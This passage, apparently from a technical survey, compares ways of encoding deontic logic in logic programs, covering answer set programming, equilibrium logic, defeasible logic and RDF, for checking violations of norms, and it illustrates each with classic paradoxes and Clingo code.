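Inferring separate obligations to arrive and to sign from an obligation to do both makes violation reports more specific. If Ada arrives but doesn't sign, a report that she violated "arrive and sign" doesn't tell her which act she missed. However, the program then contains two unmet obligations, one to do both and one to sign, so counting violations by act gives two breaches of `n2`. Counting them by norm and occasion gives one.

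Deontic logic also allows the opposite inference, from O p and O q to O(p and q). A rule for this needs a similar limit, because otherwise Clingo would build `and(sign, sign)`, then `and(and(sign, sign), sign)`, and never stop.

Splitting can also produce absurd duties. In the Good Samaritan paradox, which *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* repeats, it ought to be that Jones helps Smith, who has been robbed. If the translator writes this as O(rob and help), it follows that Smith ought to be robbed. The robbery is a condition of the duty and belongs in the body of a rule:

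```
obl(help(smith), n3) :- robbed(smith).
```

With the robbery in the body, the splitting rules have nothing to split.

### Conflicting obligations

The third case is the wet floor, with the caretaker's ban written as an obligation not to enter. From O enter and O not-enter, the logic derives O(enter and not-enter). A contradiction implies every statement, so by RM everything is obligatory, including that Ada sings. D also makes the two obligations inconsistent with each other, so every formula follows, whether or not it is about obligations. The logic would therefore derive that every member of staff has broken every rule.

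The program keeps both obligations and their names, and one more rule reports the pair:

```
clash(N, M) :- obl(X, N), obl(neg(X), M).
```

This finds only conflicts that the terms make visible. In Sartre's dilemma, a young man in occupied France ought to join the Resistance and ought to stay with his aged mother. Neither `join` nor `stay` is the negation of the other, so the program needs to be told that they exclude each other:

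```
clash(N, M) :- obl(X, N), obl(Y, M), excludes(X, Y).
excludes(join, stay).
```

Standard deontic logic also needs this information, which must hold in every ideal world, not just as a fact about France in 1942. Unlike the program, though, standard deontic logic treats logically equivalent formulas alike. If the caretaker's rule uses `stay_out(room4)` and the teacher's norm uses `enter(room4)`, the program treats them as unrelated acts until somebody connects them.

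### Operators as constraints

Several researchers have tried to get the inferences of deontic logic from a logic program. The most direct attempt is in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, by Gupta and colleagues. Its starting point is a philosophical puzzle: norms are neither true nor false, so it is unclear how one can follow logically from another. The paper treats a norm as a restriction on acceptable worlds, which in answer set programming means an integrity constraint:

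| Norm | Formula | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| p is obligatory | OB p | `:- not p.` |
| p is forbidden | IM p | `:- not -p.` |
| p is permitted | PE p | `:- -p.` |
| If q, then p is obligatory | q → OB p | `:- q, not p.` |
| It is obligatory that if q, then p | OB(q → p) | `:- q, not p.` |

The paper offers a proof that this mapping satisfies D, K and NEC. For K, suppose an answer set satisfies `:- p, not q.` and `:- not p.` The second constraint requires it to contain p, and the first then requires it to contain q, so it also satisfies `:- not q.` For D, no answer set can contain both p and -p. For NEC, a tautology holds in every answer set, so a constraint that requires a tautology never removes an answer set.

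The step for K is sound. The step for NEC holds for "if p then p", but not for "p or not-p" with strong negation, because an answer set may contain neither p nor not-p. The paper's formulas have no "or", so the theorem covers a restricted part of standard deontic logic.

In the proof, an obligation follows if its constraint removes no further answer sets. Ross's obligation then follows too. Every answer set that passes `:- not mail.` contains `mail`, so `:- not mail, not burn.` removes none of them. This is to be expected, since RM follows from K and NEC. The paper's treatment of Ross does not test this inference, because it encodes "if the letter is mailed, it is posted or burned" as two rules, `post :- mail` and `burn :- mail`, which together mean "posted and burned". It then dismisses the second rule as baseless.

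Conflicts also behave as they do in the logic. `:- not p.` and `:- not -p.` leave no answer set, and when none is left, no constraint can remove any, so everything is obligatory again. For Sartre's dilemma, the paper lets each duty lift the other:

```
join :- not stay, not join.
stay :- not join, not stay.
:- stay, join.
```

The first two rules have the same body, and each removes the answer sets in which the young man does neither. They amount to a single duty to join or stay, so the program no longer represents the two original duties. The programmer also has to notice the conflict beforehand.

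### Two tests of the mapping

The last two rows of the table have the same constraint, although the formulas differ. Suppose the university has one of these rules:

1. It ought to be that, if a teacher cancels a class, the teacher holds a replacement.
2. If a teacher cancels a class, the teacher ought to hold a replacement.

In standard deontic logic, if Ada cancels, the second rule obliges her to hold a replacement. The first does not, because she may never have cancelled in the ideal worlds. If instead she ought to cancel, say because the ceiling is unsafe, the first rule yields the obligation to hold a replacement at once, by axiom K, while the second yields nothing until she cancels. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas differ in which world the condition is evaluated in. The constraint is evaluated in only one world, so the distinction disappears.

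A constraint can also work backwards. Suppose that the record shows no replacement class and does not show whether Ada cancelled:

```
{ cancels ; replaces }.
:- cancels, not replaces.
:- replaces.
```

The first line allows cancelling and replacing but requires neither, the second states the norm, and the third states that there was no replacement. The only answer set is empty, so the program entails that Ada did not cancel. This amounts to using the norm as evidence that she obeyed it. A rule with the head `obl(replace, cd1)` and the body `cancels` would leave open whether she cancelled and allow the program to detect the violation in the case where she did.

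The mapping handles permission worse. For example, the permission for university staff to wear their identity cards becomes `:- -wears.` If the log shows that Ada is not wearing hers, the program has no answer set, just as if she had broken a rule. The constraint thus excludes a world that a permission should allow. Gupta and colleagues point out that it allows two others, one with `wears` and one without any information, and they regard this as fitting for something that is possible. If staff may also leave their cards off, the second permission adds `:- wears.`, and the program then has an answer set only if the log doesn't show whether Ada is wearing her card.

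The error arises because a constraint applies to every answer set, whereas standard deontic logic permits p if p holds in at least one ideal world. A more faithful test drops the constraint and checks whether `wears` is in any answer set that satisfies the obligations. Clingo can do this by computing the union of all answer sets.

### What holds in all best models

Kowalski and Satoh look for the best models that make all the goals true. They define an obligation O p to be a consequence of the goals if and only if p is true in every best model.

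In the letter example, the goals are "mail or sanction" and "not both mail and burn", and models without a sanction rank higher. The only best model is {mail}. Since "mail or burn" is true in it, O(mail or burn) follows, as in standard deontic logic. But `burn` is not in that model, so burning the letter is not one of the best ways to meet the goals. Kowalski and Satoh conclude that the paradox comes from confusing what an obligation implies with what satisfies it, and that programs should focus on satisfaction. That seems right for a program that chooses actions. But a program that checks for violations has to decide which consequences to list, and the definition yields more of them than it should list.

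Sartre's dilemma shows what happens in a conflict:

```
{ join ; stay }.
:- join, stay.
sanction(1) :- not join.
sanction(2) :- not stay.
:~ sanction(N). [1@1, N]
```

The two best answer sets are {join, sanction(2)} and {stay, sanction(1)}. Neither act is in both sets, so neither is obligatory, but "join or stay" is true in both and is therefore obligatory. The mapping to constraints left the same duty, but here each answer set also records which demand the young man failed to meet.

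The definition also makes established facts obligatory. Once the record contains the robbery of Smith, every model contains it, so O rob follows. Kowalski and Satoh accept this because nobody has to bring about what is already true. A report would have to filter out such obligations, or it would list Ada's late arrival as her duty.

### Deontic formulas inside rules

Gonçalves and Alferes (2012), in *Specifying and reasoning about normative systems in deontic logic programming*, keep standard deontic logic and put its formulas inside the rules of a program. Where an ordinary rule has an atom, a rule in a deontic logic program can have any formula of the logic:

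```
O(arrive and sign) ← teacher
fine               ← O sign, ¬sign
```

Deontic formulas depend on each other, but an ordinary answer set is a set of independent atoms, so it could contain O(arrive and sign) without O sign. Gonçalves and Alferes therefore allow only sets of formulas that contain all their own consequences in standard deontic logic. Any such set that contains O(arrive and sign) also contains O sign, so the program doesn't need rules that split the obligation in order to fine a teacher who doesn't sign.

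The arrow between a rule's head and body is the "if" of logic programming, not classical implication. Jones's two duties about telling his neighbours therefore need not conflict, provided that the rule for the duty to tell has his going as a condition in its body. Gonçalves and Alferes can also define when two sets of norms are equivalent. A university that rewrites its handbook in simpler language could use this definition to check that the new version obliges the same people to do the same things.

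But recovering the useful inferences also brings back Ross's obligation and the effect of conflicts. The only set that contains O enter, O not-enter and all their consequences is the set of all formulas.

### Deontic equilibrium logic

In 2023, Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, chose a smaller set of inferences. Equilibrium logic is a logical account of answer sets that also covers formulas too complex for ordinary rules. Their extension adds obligation and prohibition, and they prove that every theory in it reduces to a program in which the operators apply only to single atoms. In that program, `ob(p)` means that p is obligatory, `fb(p)` that it is forbidden and `h(p)` that it holds. For Ada and the wet floor:

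```
ob(enter) :- teaches.
fb(enter) :- wet_floor.
:- ob(P), fb(P), not h(P), not -h(P).
```

The last line weakens D by making an obligation and a prohibition of the same act inconsistent only while nothing is known about the act. Before Ada decides, the program has no answer set, which Cabalar and colleagues consider correct because her instructions contradict each other. Once the record establishes whether she entered, the program keeps both norms, and she has violated the prohibition if she entered or the obligation if she stayed out. The same line keeps a ban on fences in force when an owner who has built one has a duty to paint it white, and hence a duty to have a fence.

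An unresolved conflict still leaves everyone else without a report. Cabalar and Moar's *deolingo* describes a solver built on Clingo, with an option that turns the last line into a weak constraint and adds the name of the contested act to the answer set. The rest of the staff then get their results.

In this logic, O(p and q) is equivalent to "O p and O q", so the duty to arrive and sign splits into a duty to arrive and a duty to sign. O(p or q) is likewise equivalent to "O p or O q". According to Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, this second equivalence resolves Ross's paradox, because "mailing is obligatory or burning is obligatory" is plainly true when mailing is obligatory.

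But it also makes a real choice hard to express. Suppose that Ada must come or send a substitute:

```
ob(come) ; ob(send_sub).
-h(come).   h(send_sub).
```

Suppose a teacher must either come to class or send a substitute. If she sends a substitute and stays away, she has complied, but the program has two answer sets. In one she had to send a substitute and did, and in the other she had to come and didn't. A checker that reads only the first answer set it finds may therefore wrongly report a violation. To avoid this, it should report a violation only if one occurs in every answer set. Alternatively, the programmer can replace the two options with a single obligation to cover the class. Cabalar and colleagues acknowledge that their approach loses expressive power with compound obligations.

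Logic programs leave the programmer to decide how duties about one act carry over to another. For example, a ban on fences suggests a ban on white fences, since a white fence is a fence. But if the program always derives the second ban from the first, an owner who has built a fence of unknown colour is both required to paint it white and forbidden to have a white fence, so the program has no answer set. Cabalar and colleagues therefore derive the second ban only while nobody has violated the first. The deontic logic rule RM allows no such exceptions.

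Their conditional obligation also avoids the ambiguity that the 2025 mapping ignores. Suppose that owners with a fence must put up a mailbox. The operator O(mailbox | fence) expands into two rules:

```
ob(mailbox) :- h(fence).
ob(mailbox) :- ob(fence), not -h(fence).
```

A fence triggers the duty, and so does an obligation to have a fence, unless the owner has already failed to meet it.

The solver, deolingo, distinguishes three statuses of an obligation that matter to a checker. An obligation is violated if its negation is established, non-fulfilled if its fulfilment is not established, and undetermined if neither is established. Like the rules with `-done` and `unknown`, these statuses distinguish a recorded absence from a log with no entry. The solver can also explain its conclusions using sentences that the programmer attaches to the rules. However, its obligations do not include the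 names of the norms that produce them, so `ob101` and the building rule would again produce a single obligation.

### Adding time

None of these logics represents time. Soldà and colleagues add operators such as "next" and "until" to deontic equilibrium logic, which lets it express duties to act at once, to maintain a condition until a deadline, and to do something once before a deadline. Deciding whether a set of formulas in their full logic can be satisfied is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can need exponentially large memory in the worst case. They identify a fragment that needs only polynomial memory and still covers planning with norms.

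Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor had taken a different route in 2005. They started from defeasible logic and attached times to the statements in its rules. Ada's case might look like this, with minutes counted from 10:00:

```
ob101: class begins at 0       => O enter     at each minute 0 to 10
fl2:   floor wet from -5 to 12 => O not-enter at each minute -5 to 12
```

If neither rule is superior, the logic derives neither conclusion for minutes 0 to 10, and it derives the ban for the other minutes. A conflict therefore blocks conclusions only while it lasts. As in untimed defeasible logic, a reader of the output cannot tell a blocked obligation from one that never existed. The logic also does not derive "sign" from "arrive and sign" unless a rule provides that step.

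Soldà and colleagues object that temporal defeasible logic supports reasoning only about particular time points or intervals, with no operators like "until", and that nobody has yet implemented a theorem prover for it. The first objection matters little for `ob101`, whose deadline is a number. The second matters more to anyone who wants to run the norms, but a programmer can still write timed rules by hand in a logic program, as the earlier rule for unpaid invoices shows.

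### Obligations as records in a database

In *Deontic Logic Reified*, Robaldo designs a logic for checking data in RDF, a standard format that stores information as three-part statements such as "John pays rent". Each act, state and obligation is an object with its own name. John's obligation to pay his rent is an object of the type "pay" with the status "obligatory", John as the agent and the rent as the thing to pay. His payment is another object, with the status "really exists". An existing act complies with an obligation if it has the same type and the same value for every property that the obligation specifies. If John pays his rent by card at 3:15 p.m., he complies, because the obligation does not specify a method or time.

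A similar rule infers a violation when an act matches a prohibition. The basic rules do not infer a violation from the absence of an act, so they infer none when a tenant never pays. An axiom helps if somebody also enters the opposite of the obligatory act as an object. For example, if leaving is obligatory, the axiom makes staying forbidden, so a recorded stay is a violation. Ada's log is empty, so the rules still infer no violation. Robaldo then adds exceptions and times to these basic rules.

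He omits earlier axioms for "and" and "or" because they are complicated and he seldom needs them for his test data. An obligation to mail a letter therefore does not imply Ross's obligation to mail it or burn it, and an obligation to do two things does not imply an obligation to do each. He also leaves out conflict detection, so the database can contain two contradictory obligations without a warning, although arbitrary conclusions do not follow from them.

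Although each obligation is an object, the object may not identify every norm behind it. The rules create a new object only if the database has no matching one, which stops them from running forever. If `ob101` has already created Ada's duty to arrive, a building rule for the same arrival adds nothing. Whichever rule runs first creates the duty, and the other norm is not recorded. Including the norm's name among the object's properties would solve this.

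The approach's strength is that it covers real law, whereas the other logics in this comparison are mostly illustrated with examples about fences and letters. Robaldo translated the norms in Chapter II of the GDPR, the European data protection regulation, which he took from a knowledge base of 966 formulas. His program ran faster on them than his earlier system for RDF data.

### Which inferences each approach supports

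For finding violations, the most useful of these inferences is from a joint duty to each of its parts, which takes two rules. A program with `obl` terms can make this inference without also deriving Ross's obligation, and without a conflict between duties making its other conclusions useless. However, it cannot recognise that two differently worded norms require the same thing, as the logics built on standard deontic logic can. The event calculus has no special rules for obligations and treats them as fluents like any others, so it draws the same inferences as `obl` terms and adds the times at which each duty holds.

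| Approach | From "mail" to "mail or burn" | From "arrive and sign" to "sign" | Unresolved conflict | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with `obl` terms | No | With an added rule | Both duties, which a rule can flag | Duty and named violation |
| Standard deontic logic | Yes | Yes | Everything follows | Duty remains, norm has no name |
| Norms as constraints (2025) | Yes, in effect | Yes, in effect | No answer set | Duty lifted, or no answer set |
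| Best models | Yes, but burning does not satisfy the goal | Yes | Neither duty alone | Numbered sanction, duty lost |
| Deontic logic programs | Yes | Yes | Everything follows | Duty remains, rules can add sanctions |
| Deontic equilibrium logic | Only as "O mail or O burn" | Yes | No answer set until the agent acts, then both duties | Duty and violation, norm has no name |
| Temporal defeasible deontic logic | No | With an added rule | Neither duty while they overlap | Violation if a rule derives it |
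| Deontic Logic Reified, basic rules | No | No | Both duties, with no warning | Link from the act to the prohibition |
| Event calculus | No | With an added rule | Both duties, which a rule can flag | Dated violation, named if the fluent has a name |
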